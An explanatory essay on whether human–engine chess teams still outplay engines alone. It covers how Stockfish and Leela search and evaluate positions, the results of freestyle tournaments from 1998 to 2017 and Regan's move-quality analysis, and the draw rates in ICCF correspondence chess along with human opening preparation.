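# Does human judgment still add value in choosing chess moves?

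## How do engines choose moves, and what would it mean for a human to add value?

A chess engine is a program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. Stockfish, the best known, is free and plays better than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. Engines overtook the world's best players between 1997 and 2006. But for some years afterwards, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine working alone, most famously in freestyle tournaments, which were timed events open to any mix of people and programs. A team of a human and one or more engines, in which the human makes the final choice, is called a centaur. The centaur later became a stock example in arguments that human–AI teams should beat AI alone in other fields because human–engine teams once beat engines at chess.

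Engines have improved greatly since then. Whether a person can still improve an engine's choice of move is mostly an empirical question, but it also depends on what counts as an improvement, because a team can play far better than its human member and still worse than its engine.

### How Stockfish picks a move

Suppose it is White's turn. The engine lists White's legal moves, of which there are 20 in the starting position and usually more in the middle of a game. It then lists Black's replies to each move, White's replies to those, and so on, which produces a branching tree of possible games. The tree has to stop somewhere, so the engine gives the position at the end of each branch a number, called its evaluation, with higher numbers better for White. It then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White always picks the branch with the highest number and Black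 the branch with the lowest. Each layer of the tree is one half-move (one turn by one side), and the number of layers is the search depth. The engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, and so on, so that it always has a move ready when its time runs out.

The size of the tree is a problem. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking just six half-moves ahead means 729 million final positions. Alpha-beta pruning removes much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has finished with White's move A and found that Black's best reply leaves White half a pawn ahead. It turns to move B, and the first reply it tries leaves White a pawn behind. It can reject B without checking Black's other replies, because they might make B even worse for White but cannot make it better than A.

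Stockfish also cuts branches that merely look unpromising. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, it skips some branches until a later, deeper round, searches others to a reduced depth, and extends a few, such as those with checks, beyond the nominal depth. This leaves a very thin tree, and at depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move. Since 1.5^50 is roughly 640 million, it could search selected lines 50 half-moves deep while examining fewer positions than a full search six half-moves deep. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions per second. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this extra cutting can discard a good move. The developers say that Stockfish misses some short checkmates until it reaches a high depth, although plain minimax would have found them early.

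The evaluation at the end of each branch comes from a small neural network, a function that developers tune by training it on example positions. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes an early version. The network receives the position as two lists of 41,024 zeros and ones, one from each king's point of view. Each list records that king's square together with which other pieces stand where. The first layer turns each list into 256 numbers, and three much smaller layers reduce the combined 512 numbers to a single score.

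Nearly all of the network's parameters (about 10.5 million, against 17,500 for everything else) sit in that first layer, but the engine almost never has to compute it from scratch. An ordinary move changes two entries in the list, and a capture changes three, so the engine adds and subtracts a few columns of numbers and keeps the rest. The name "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, refers to this method, which makes the network fast enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor.

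Before August 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that experts had written by hand from familiar chess concepts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a test of 60,000 fast games between that version and one that used a neural network instead of the formula, with the same search. The version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale explained below. The developers removed the handwritten formula altogether in 2023. So the engine became stronger when a network replaced one kind of human chess judgment, the kind that people could put into rules.

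An evaluation of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw, so the score no longer has much to do with counting pawns. These probabilities come from games that Stockfish played against itself, so a human with a +1.0 position should not expect the same chance of winning.

In endgames with few pieces, an engine can look up the result in a tablebase instead of estimating it. A tablebase is a database that gives the result of each position under perfect play, and complete tablebases currently cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Programmers build them by starting from final positions and working backwards. When Stockfish's search reaches a position the tablebase lists as won, the engine reports a score close to 200, far outside the normal range. Human judgment can't improve on the result a tablebase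 gives, though a person might still care how quickly or how instructively the win comes.

### Leela's different approach

The other relevant engine, Leela Chess Zero (usually called Leela), grew out of an attempt to reproduce AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat an earlier version of Stockfish in 2017. Leela's network is much larger than Stockfish's and needs a graphics processor to run well. For each position, the network estimates how the game will end and assigns probabilities to the possible next moves. Early versions started with only the rules and learned by playing against themselves.

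Leela also searches differently, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree one position at a time. In each round it follows the branch with the best mix of good results so far, high probability according to the network, and few previous visits. It evaluates one new position at the end of that branch, then updates the averages back up the tree. Moves that keep doing well get more visits, and the engine normally plays the most visited one. In 2021 cp4space put Leela's speed at about 40,000 positions per second, against some 50 million for Stockfish. Hardware has improved since then, but Leela still examines far fewer positions and evaluates each one much more thoroughly.

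For a while the two approaches were about equal. Leela beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for engines. Stockfish has won every season since mid-2020, but part of its strength now comes from Leela. Its developers trained Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. A human partner could most naturally help with an engine's blind spots, but another engine with different strengths can help with those too, and Stockfish already has some of that help built in.

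### The gap in strength

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A player 200 points weaker than the opponent expects about 0.24. With a gap of 800 points the exponent is 2, so the weaker side expects 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.0099. That is one point in 100 games: a single win and 99 losses, say, or two draws and 98 losses.

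Stockfish 19, the current version, came out on 5 September 2026. In the Stockfish team's tests, it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost (two games from the same opening with colours switched). In November 2026, CCRL, a volunteer group that plays engines against each other, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in games with 15 minutes for 40 moves. The best human players are rated somewhat above 2800.

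Human and engine rating lists are not on the same scale. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player on a list would not change any prediction. Each list therefore needs a fixed reference, and ratings from lists with different references cannot be compared. A Swedish group of testers calibrated its engine list with games against people in 2000, but the top engines now play almost entirely among themselves. Ratings differ even between engine lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same program, Stockfish 18, at 4093 in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and at 3829 in Chess324, which shuffles fewer of them.

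The Stockfish developers call rating their engine on a human scale "an almost impossible task". To measure the gap, a person would have to play the engine until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. The 800-point example therefore only illustrates how large the gap might be and is not a measurement.

Chess engines have overtaken the best human players. In 1997 Deep Blue, a specialised IBM machine, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Three matches between top players and commercially available programs in 2002 and 2003 were tied. In 2006 the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary computer, and there has been no major match of this kind since. In 2014 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth highest rated player in the world, played two games against Stockfish 5 with the white pieces and an extra pawn.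 Stockfish played without an opening book or tablebase and still won 1.5–0.5.

### What engines learned first

Choosing a move takes several skills, which a single number for strength doesn't distinguish. Tactical calculation means working through concrete sequences, such as "if I take, you take back, and then I have a check that wins the rook." Positional judgment means telling which of two positions is better when nothing is about to happen by force. Long-term planning means setting a goal many moves away, such as moving a knight to a particular square or opening one side of the board, and choosing moves that serve it.

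Engines mastered tactics first, because search is good at tactics. This gave the early centaurs a sensible division of labour. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes how the engine calculated and checked for mistakes, while the human supplied strategic judgment, candidate moves and plans. Engines took longer to master positional judgment. Leela's results in 2018 and 2019 are good evidence that they had done so, since an engine that looks at so few positions has to judge them well to compete. Stockfish added its own neural network in 2020.

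Planning is the hardest of these to assess. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that 63 dealt with the choice of a move but only 17 with planning. They point out that a strong move does not prove there was a plan behind it. An engine may use deep search and a well-trained evaluation to reach the same move that a good plan would lead to. If the engine finds the right move without a plan, a person with a plan still has nothing to correct. Human planning adds value to the choice only where it leads to a better move than the engine's. This is most likely in positions whose outcome lies beyond the engine's search and which its network also misjudges. Fortresses, in which the side with more material cannot break through, are the usual example.

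### Augmentation and synergy

Ciancarini and Pareschi separate two things that the phrase "adding value" runs together. Write P(H) for the performance of the human alone, P(A) for the engine alone, and P(H+A) for the team. Then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

A team of human and engine achieves augmentation if it plays better than the unaided human, and synergy if it plays better than its stronger member, which in chess is now the engine.

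Suppose that each of them plays 100 games against the same set of strong opponents. These numbers are invented:

| Who plays | Points | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 5 | – | – |
| Engine alone | 60 | – | – |
| Team, human sometimes overrides the engine | 55 | +50 | −5 |
| Team, human always plays the engine's move | 60 | +55 | 0 |
| Team, human's overrides help on balance | 62 | +57 | +2 |

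The first team scored 55 points, compared with 5 for the human alone, but the engine alone would have scored 60. The second team shows that augmentation proves little about whether the human adds value, because anyone who can copy moves from a screen can match the engine's score, and the weaker the person is, the larger the augmentation. With the engine, its hardware and its thinking time held fixed, a team can score above 60 only through overrides, moves that the human plays instead of the one the engine prefers, and those overrides must gain more in total than they lose.

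Whether human judgment still adds value in choosing chess moves is therefore a question about synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect the human contribution to get worse as the gap between engine and human widens, because a person has fewer chances to improve on the engine's choices but can still spoil them. They call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel". Their argument describes a tendency, so a person who rarely overrides the engine and knows when to do it could still add value.

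Synergy is also hard to detect. From balanced openings, top engines now draw almost every game against opponents of similar strength, so slightly greater skill seldom changes the result. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that amounts to only about 60 Elo points. To measure small differences, they typically play tens of thousands of games, often from lopsided openings to reduce draws. A human team cannot play that many games. If four games in five are drawn, a team that is 20 points stronger than its engine would need around 240 games against it to distinguish that advantage from chance at the usual 95% level, and a team that is 5 points stronger would need nearly 4,000.

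## How did human–engine teams fare against engines alone in timed games?

The record of human–engine teams in timed games runs from 1998 to 2017, and no event was long enough to reliably detect an advantage of 20 Elo points. The teams also differed from the engines they faced in hardware and opening preparation, so a team's win did not always come from human judgment. Still, the teams probably had a real lead over engines around 2005, but by 2017 any lead in either direction was too small to measure.

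### León, 1998

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov met the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, for a match in which both players could use a computer. Each had the engine Fritz 5 and ChessBase 7.0, a program for searching collections of earlier games. They played six games, with one hour per player in each. They could consult the database in two games and only the engine in the other four. The match ended 3–3.

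Kasparov called this format advanced chess, and it assumed that the player would supply the plans and the engine would check them for tactical flaws. The engine often rated two moves about equally, and the player then chose between them on strategic grounds. Kasparov hoped for games with good plans and no blunders. He said afterwards that "it's all over once someone gets a won position", presumably because the engine would keep the winning side from letting the opponent escape.

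Viswanathan Anand won the León event in each of the next three years, then lost to Kramnik in 2002. These matches show how elite players used an engine, but not whether they improved on it, because both sides were human–engine teams. A grandmaster who made his engine's choices worse could still win if his opponent weakened his own engine's choices even more. Testing whether the human helped required events that engines could enter alone.

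### The PAL/CSS tournaments, 2005–2008

Freestyle tournaments let human–engine teams play against engines alone in timed games. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them between 2005 and 2008, with 132,000 euros in total prizes, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran them on ChessBase's server. A grandmaster with a laptop could face a group of friends with several machines, or an engine playing alone. Most events gave each side 60 to 90 minutes plus extra seconds for each move.

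The first tournament, in June 2005, produced the most famous result in centaur chess. The winner, ZackS, turned out to be two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated roughly 1,700 and 1,400. Those are ordinary club ratings, more than 1,000 points below the best grandmasters. They ran engines on three computers at once, compared the results, and steered the programs into lines they thought needed deeper analysis before deciding what to play. Kasparov thought their skill in "coaching" the computers had outweighed both the chess knowledge of the grandmasters in the field and the faster hardware of other entrants.

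He drew a general lesson that *AI in Chess* (2026) and many other accounts quote. He said that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The 2005 result supports the second claim better than the first. Grandmasters with engines did lose to amateurs with engines. But the strongest computer in the field, an Abu Dhabi machine with special-purpose chips called Hydra, played badly because of mistakes by its operators and software, which had little to do with its strength. Hydra entered once without human intervention and once with it, scoring 3.5 and 4 points out of 8, and neither entry reached the quarter-finals. Later the same month, using half its processors, Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5.5–0.5.

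A much slower contest against Hydra provides somewhat better evidence. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster whose rating in ordinary chess never passed 2128, played an older version of Hydra with the help of other programs and won both games of a six-month match. He then drew a third game against the version that had beaten Adams, finishing in December 2005. Three games are very few, and Nickel had days for each move, so the match was closer to correspondence chess than to freestyle, where players have minutes. But his engines ran on far less powerful hardware than Hydra's, so his own contribution to the results was probably large.

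An entry named Zor_Champ won the second PAL/CSS event, in April 2006, with 5.5 out of 7, a full point ahead of the field. Some accounts say that teams won every PAL/CSS event, which is true only if Zor_Champ counts as a team. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, calls it a team from the United Arab Emirates and adds that the program Hydra "drove" it. Hydra used all 64 of its processors. Nickel mentions no move that a person chose, and other lists give Hydra as the winner. Zor_Champ entered as a team, but its win is weak evidence that human judgment beat engines, and may even be evidence for the reverse.

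Vasik Rajlich, an International Master who created the engine Rybka, came second in that tournament playing together with his program. Rybka on its own, with another person only operating it, came third. A difference of one place in one tournament is only weak evidence that Rajlich helped, particularly as the two entries may have had different hardware and openings.

The organisers evidently thought people needed more time to be useful. The second tournament allowed 45 minutes per player plus 5 seconds per move. Nickel, who reported on it for the organisers, announced that they would probably return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds, so that people could play "a more constructive role" against entrants who relied on engines alone. Rajlich won the third and sixth events. The other winners, Jiri Dufek, Dagh Nielsen, Anson Williams and Eros Riccio, were also known for their work with engines rather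 than as top grandmasters.

In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) judged that the results of 2005–2008 had favoured the centaurs, "despite some occasional spectacular success of the machines". He promoted freestyle chess and directed tournaments, so he had reasons to think well of it. Centaurs did better in round-robin tournaments, where everyone knew their opponents in advance, than in open tournaments with pairings at short notice, because they had time to choose an opening for a particular opponent and analyse it deeply. The engines, meanwhile, drew a relatively large number of games, especially with White. Some of the centaurs' lead therefore came from human preparation, much of it done before the game started.

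### How good were the moves?

Placings in a tournament may depend on one or two games. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, analysed the moves instead. He first analysed the freestyle games in 2010 with Rybka 3, but many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so they might have scored well simply by agreeing with a later version of their own engine. In 2013 he repeated the work in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* with the newly released Stockfish 4. Only Stockfish's ancestor, Glaurung, had existed when the tournaments took place.

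His unit was a performance, meaning the moves that one entrant played in one event, or in a ten-game piece of a longer match. Each had to include at least 100 moves. The PAL/CSS tournaments supplied 850 performances. For comparison he had 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, of which 425 came from international computer tournaments and 424 from matches by CEGT, a group that tests engines against each other. Stockfish examined every position to depth 19, and Regan calculated three measures of quality:

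- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice;
- the average error per move, in pawns, according to Stockfish;
- the same error scaled to the evaluation of the position, so that losing half a pawn counts for less when one side is already well ahead.

He left out positions in which either side was more than three pawns ahead.

Freestyle entrants did better than engines alone at matching Stockfish's moves, taking 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They fell slightly short of the engines on the two measures of error. Regan traced this to the CEGT matches, which had much lower errors than the other computer events. CEGT also used a slower time limit, with two hours for the first 40 moves, so its engines had more time than most freestyle players did.

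The measures can disagree because one counts how often a player departs from Stockfish's choice and the others measure how much those departures lose. In an invented example, a centaur matches Stockfish on 60% of its moves and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the rest, for an average error of 0.040. An engine that matches on only 56% but loses 0.09 pawns on each of the rest has a slightly lower average error, 0.0396. Regan's results are consistent with teams that found the best move more often and made a few larger mistakes, but they could have other explanations. A list of the top 50 also favours whichever group varies more from one performance to the next, so it is a better guide to the best teams than to the typical one.

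Regan acknowledged that Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move and ran on a single processor thread, far less time and processing power than the players had. He thought it could still measure quality overall, comparing it to a net that lets most particles through but can still show which of two bodies of water contains more. When he added engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event, freestyle kept its lead in matching, and the gap in error narrowed. If anything, this comparison was unfair to the teams, since the engines were newer than theirs.

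Regan's method also counted a better move as an error if a person found it and Stockfish 4, searching to depth 19, did not, which could hide some synergy between people and engines. This matters less for games from 2005 than it would for recent ones, because Stockfish 4 was much stronger than the engines of the time and would have found many improvements on their moves. Regan's study is reasonable evidence that the best freestyle teams of 2005–2008 chose moves at least as well as engines alone, and perhaps a little better. It does not show how much of this came from people and how much from running several engines at once.

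Regan's page was a companion to *Average Is Over*, a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen. By 2013, Cowen already found it hard to see any major advantage for human–engine teams over engines alone.

### A grandmaster and an old engine against Stockfish

A July 2014 experiment tested whether a grandmaster could make up the difference between a weaker engine and a stronger one. The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by a six-year-old version of Rybka rated about 3050, played four games against Stockfish 5, rated about 3290. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and Stockfish had no opening book.

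Naroditsky and Rybka lost the first three games to Stockfish and drew the fourth. By the Elo formula, an engine 240 points weaker than its opponent expects about 0.2 points per game, or 0.8 points in four games, and they scored 0.5. There is no sign that Naroditsky improved Rybka's play, though the match was far too short to show that he made it worse.

Naroditsky explains many of his choices in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* and often gives Rybka's assessment as well. Few other centaur games have notes this candid about whether the human or the engine chose a move. In the table, three dots before a move mean that Black played it.

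| Game | Decision | Relation to Rybka | Naroditsky's later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.h3 | Followed its first choice | Lost a pawn and effectively the game |
| 1 | 28.a5 | Overrode it | Gave up the last chance of counterplay in a bad position |
| 2 | 16...bxa5 | Overrode it | Correct, since Rybka's move led to serious difficulties |
| 2 | 56...h4 | Followed a choice it held briefly | Threw away a probable draw |
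| 3 | 15.Ne2 | Overrode it | Handed over the initiative in a roughly equal position |
| 4 | King's Indian Defence | Overrode it | Led to a blocked position and a draw |

Two of the four overrides in the table worked. Both kept the position closed, and Naroditsky had good reason to trust his own judgment there because he knew that engines of the time handled closed positions less well. In the fourth game, Stockfish let him block the board, kept evaluating its own position as better, and moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves until the rules made the game a draw. The overrides that failed came in positions where he was panicking or had lost faith in Rybka. In the first game, he also saw an attack on his king coming that Rybka overlooked, but seeing it did not change the result.

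He also went wrong when he followed the engine. By move 56 of the second game he was exhausted, and he played the move Rybka preferred at that moment without letting it search longer or thinking for himself. Leaving the moves to Rybka would at least have avoided mistakes from fatigue. Still, Rybka was much weaker than his opponent, so the match is weak evidence of how a grandmaster might have done with Stockfish 5's help against Stockfish 5.

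### The Freestyle Battle, 2014

A stronger test of that kind had begun earlier in 2014 on the server Infinity Chess. In the Freestyle Battle, 30 invited players from freestyle, correspondence and computer chess were each to play all the others, with 90 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. The prize fund was $20,000. Before each round, players could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine run alone with a specially prepared opening book. Sixteen always chose to play as centaurs, and only two relied entirely on engines.

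After 18 of the 29 rounds, Anson Williams of England led on tie-break. Nickel, the tournament director, counted 96 games between centaurs and engines, of which the centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. That score of 53.5–42.5 corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points.

Some of the centaurs' lead came from the draw for colours, which gave them White in 54 games and Black in only 42. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. With equal colours, the same percentages would give them 54.4%, or about 31 Elo points. Two equally strong sides would produce a difference that large roughly one time in eight. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' strength was in exploiting an advantage from the opening, and that without one their superiority almost vanished.

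Hardware also affected the results. Two participants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine, Cryptic, on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores, when four or six were typical. This was the strongest engine setup in the tournament, and the centaurs did not outperform it. Cryptic played 30 of the 96 games and scored 50%, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. The centaurs' entire surplus came from the other 66 games, in which they scored 58%.

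According to Nickel, a person could help by spending extra time on a critical position, comparing several engines, or choosing between moves with equal evaluations. The person could also aim for positions that exposed a known weakness in the opponent's engine.

In a ninth-round game, a player missed a chance to help his engines in another way. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, had to choose between exchanging queens and continuing his attack with a queen check. His engines evaluated both options as roughly drawn, so he trusted them and exchanged queens. The check would have won because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit became clear only about ten moves later. In later tests, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check, and Houdini, another leading engine, showed the first hint of it after 80 minutes. But when someone entered the check and the obvious moves after it,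 Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute.

Playing the first few moves of a line on the analysis board helps because the engine then starts its search closer to the critical point, so it can search further beyond it and is less likely to discard the right branch early. A person who suspects that a line is interesting can therefore improve the engine's choice without being able to calculate the line. However, another engine can also identify a line worth examining. Fuller later said that he had noticed the strength of the check during the game, while Günes was still thinking, because his own engine, Komodo, was analysing it.

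Human involvement also had disadvantages. An engine plays its prepared opening moves instantly, gaining 15 seconds for each, and keeps analysing without interruption while its opponent thinks. A centaur loses time operating the programs and entering moves by hand, and may enter the wrong one. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games that turned on such errors. In one, a player's mouse slipped and put the queen on the wrong square instead of making a capture. In another, a mistaken input allowed checkmate in a game that should have been a draw. When two teams are nearly equal in analysis, a single slip can outweigh the benefit of human judgment.

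### Did engines win in 2017?

The last large test was the Ultimate Challenge, which Infinity Chess held in April and May 2017 with about 80 entrants and another $20,000 in prizes. An engine, Zor, finished first. The best centaur, a German playing as Thomas A. Anderson, came third. Popular accounts cite this result as evidence that engines had overtaken teams. Participants remembered it differently, and some thought centaurs had given the best two performances.

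The standings explain much of the conflict. Ozymandias and Steamhammer, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread about the event, give a table after about 20 rounds. Ozymandias, who was playing in the tournament, had changed some results where a disconnection or slip of the mouse had decided the game, so his figures are not the official ones. These are the leading entries that had played 20 games in one mode:

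| Entry | Mode | Wins | Draws | Losses | Points | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 3 | 17 | 0 | 11.5 | 2600 |
| Soloman | Engine | 3 | 17 | 0 | 11.5 | 2594 |
| Thomas A. Anderson | Centaur | 2 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 2 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 2588 |
| Deepthroat | Centaur | 2 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 2578 |
| Woodrun | Engine | 3 | 16 | 1 | 11 | 2566 |

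Zor had one more win than Anderson in 20 games, and their performance ratings differed by 11 points. Distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would take several hundred games. Across the whole table, centaurs scored 209.5 points from 425 appearances, or 49.3%. That total includes games between two centaurs, which always average 50%, and a few very weak centaur entries. It does not suggest that either side was clearly ahead.

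The official result was even closer. It seems that Zor, Soloman and Anderson finished level on points and that the tie-break put the two engines ahead of the centaur. In a later thread, Ozymandias's *$20,000 ICUC*, Anderson wrote that only the tie-break had left him in third place, and Ozymandias mentioned that Soloman had tied for first. The first tie-break was the Buchholz system, which adds up the scores of a player's opponents and so depends heavily on the pairings. During the tournament, the organisers announced that they would exclude each player's two lowest-scoring opponents. Ozymandias considered this a rule change that helped Zor, which had met two opponents rated more than 200 points below it.

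Ozymandias also calculated performances after setting aside wins he considered irregular, such as those in which the loser's opening book had led straight into a bad position. Centaurs then took the first two places, and Soloman fell to 17th. In *$20,000 ICUC* (Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias), he described the gap between those centaurs and the best engines as "negligible". He still thought a centaur played better than an engine, but in his view the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength". He had run an engine in 18 of his own 20 games, so he had no obvious reason to favor the centaurs. However, he relied on his own judgment in deciding which games to exclude, and someone else might have excluded others.

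Ozymandias found eight games that the tournament's database had labelled with the wrong playing mode. He said that the organisers later deleted the labels, so nobody can now easily repeat the count from that database.

Both versions can therefore be right. An engine won the tournament on tie-break, and two centaurs led one participant's corrected list. Neither result shows whether engines had become better than teams by 2017.

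The few decisive games were also poor evidence of human judgment during play. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained the opening book Cerebellum, wrote in the same discussion that most wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants. Jef Kaan, a centaur player, said he had outplayed engines by looking at several evaluations at critical moments and choosing an aggressive move that fitted his intuition. Ozymandias replied that in one of Kaan's wins the opponent's book had already left it in a "pretty bad position" by move 11, although he gave Kaan more credit for another win. When almost every game is a draw, a player can do well by avoiding mistakes and winning the occasional game in which an opponent's opening book leads to a bad position.

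### Who did well with an engine?

The tournament results don't settle Kasparov's other claim, that skill with the machine mattered more than skill at chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested a similar claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*. They compared how 112 people performed in ordinary chess, centaur chess, and engine chess, where the human selects and adjusts the program but does not choose the moves. All 112 had played in centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017 and had ordinary chess ratings on record. Their average rating was slightly above 1,800, while the engines averaged 3,155.

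In 4,929 ordinary games, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation in the sample) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In 905 centaur (human–engine team) games, the human's chess rating had no detectable effect on winning and a statistically significant but small effect on losing. The paper's coefficients imply that 183 extra points cut the odds of losing rather than drawing by about 15% in centaur chess, compared with 52% in ordinary chess. The 122 engine games showed no clear effect of rating, but a modest effect could have gone undetected in so small a sample.

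The games also became more alike. Draws made up 39% of games in ordinary chess, 54% in centaur chess and 77% in engine chess. Krakowski and colleagues used Stockfish 10 to evaluate the moves and found that players made serious mistakes in centaur games at about 16% of the rate in ordinary games, and unusually good moves at 42% of the ordinary rate. The engine prevented most of the blunders that a stronger human player would otherwise have avoided or punished, which removed most of the advantage of being stronger.

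Some players nevertheless did consistently better than others. Krakowski and colleagues attribute this to skill in working with engines, such as selecting, tuning and supervising them. They measured this skill by a player's earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments or, alternatively, by how many different engines the player had used. It was unrelated to ordinary chess ability and, in some analyses, negatively correlated with it. Engine strength did not explain who won, probably because everyone could get a strong engine.

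This supports Kasparov's view that a weak player with a good process could compete with a strong player who had a worse one. But centaurs (human–engine teams) played each other in the centaur tournaments, so the comparison doesn't show whether a team was stronger than its engine alone. And a measure based on earlier results can show that some players were consistently better at using engines, but not how. They may have known when to override the engine, or they may have prepared better openings and then let the engine choose the moves.

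## What do people contribute in correspondence chess, where engines are allowed?

Correspondence chess gives people much more time to help an engine than freestyle chess did. Players send their moves through a server and can spend days or weeks on each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, normally gives each player 50 days for every ten moves. It permits engines, and its latest rules require every rated event to allow them (ICCF, 2026). A player can leave an engine running on one position for a week, explore side lines by hand, and then choose a different move from the engine's.

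Correspondence chess is also the best test still running, since the last large freestyle tournament took place in 2017. But it has no control group, because every entrant is a person with engines. Like the León matches, it compares teams with teams. It can still show whether some people contribute more than others. If they do, and everyone has a similar engine, the better contributors should win games.

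### Draws in the world championship finals

A final normally has 17 players who each play every other player once, for a total of 136 games. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* give the result tables for those two older finals. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) prints the table for the 32nd final, which Edwards won, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the figures for the 33rd.

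| Final | Years | Decisive games | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 35 | 101 | 74% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 13 | 123 | 90% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 17 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 10 | 126 | 93% |

Most of the decisive games in the last two of these finals had little to do with anyone's choice of moves. In the 32nd, the German player Steffen Bock lost 13 games and drew three. A post on Chess.com, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, points out that only four of the other 120 games had a winner, so 97% of them were drawn. All 17 decisive games ended in resignation. But a contributor to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even. The contributor suspected special circumstances, which seems likely, because players don't usually resign in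 level positions.

In the 33rd final, every game that both players could finish was a draw. The only ten wins went to opponents of Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion who died before finishing those games. These ten players drew all their other games and shared the title. The other six drew all 16 of their games, including the one against Dronov, and finished half a point behind.

The two finals therefore had 27 decisive games in total, and 23 of them involved Bock or Dronov. One of the other four was Edwards's win over Miroslav Michálek. In a second article from 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards attributes one of his two wins in the final to a clerical error. He doesn't name the opponent, but his other win was against Bock, so the error was probably Michálek's. If so, better play decided at most three of the 272 games.

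That win also settled the championship. Four players finished with two wins and 14 draws, and Edwards took the title by 68.25 to 68 on a tie-break that gives more credit for beating opponents who score well. All four had beaten Bock, but Edwards's other win was against Michálek, who finished half a point above the players the other three beat for their other wins.

The next final has continued the trend. It started in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the ICCF could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) shows that 54% of the final's games, about 57 of 105, had finished by late August 2026, all of them in draws. Despite the draws, entries for the championship's preliminary stage rose by 23% in 2026.

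### Choosing openings for a particular opponent

Edwards insists that the best correspondence players don't let their computers choose the moves. They do much of their work before the first move, when they have a month to study their opponents' earlier games. In a 2016 qualifying tournament, Edwards faced Arild Haugen in a well-known line of the French Defence. Engines preferred a pawn move, 9.a3, but Edwards had prepared an active continuation against Haugen's previous answer to the knight move 9.Nd1. He played 9.Nd1, Haugen repeated the answer, and Edwards won.

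Edwards sensibly overrode the engine, but he didn't need to evaluate the position better than it did. He knew which reply this opponent was likely to choose, whereas an engine calculates on the basis that the opponent will play the best reply.

Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, works in much the same way. Interviewed in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), he describes searching opponents' games for lines in their favourite openings that nobody has properly tested against them. He also varies his own openings because his opponents are doing the same research on him.

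A player's choice of opening can also hurt their chances. Edwards likes the Kan variation of the Sicilian Defence when he plays at the board, but thinks it risks a loss in correspondence chess. He advises players to give up personal favourites. When he has White, he looks for openings that keep plenty of pieces on the board and fix the pawns in place, even if the engine's evaluation is 0.00. He avoids long forced sequences because an opponent's engine can check them all the way to a draw.

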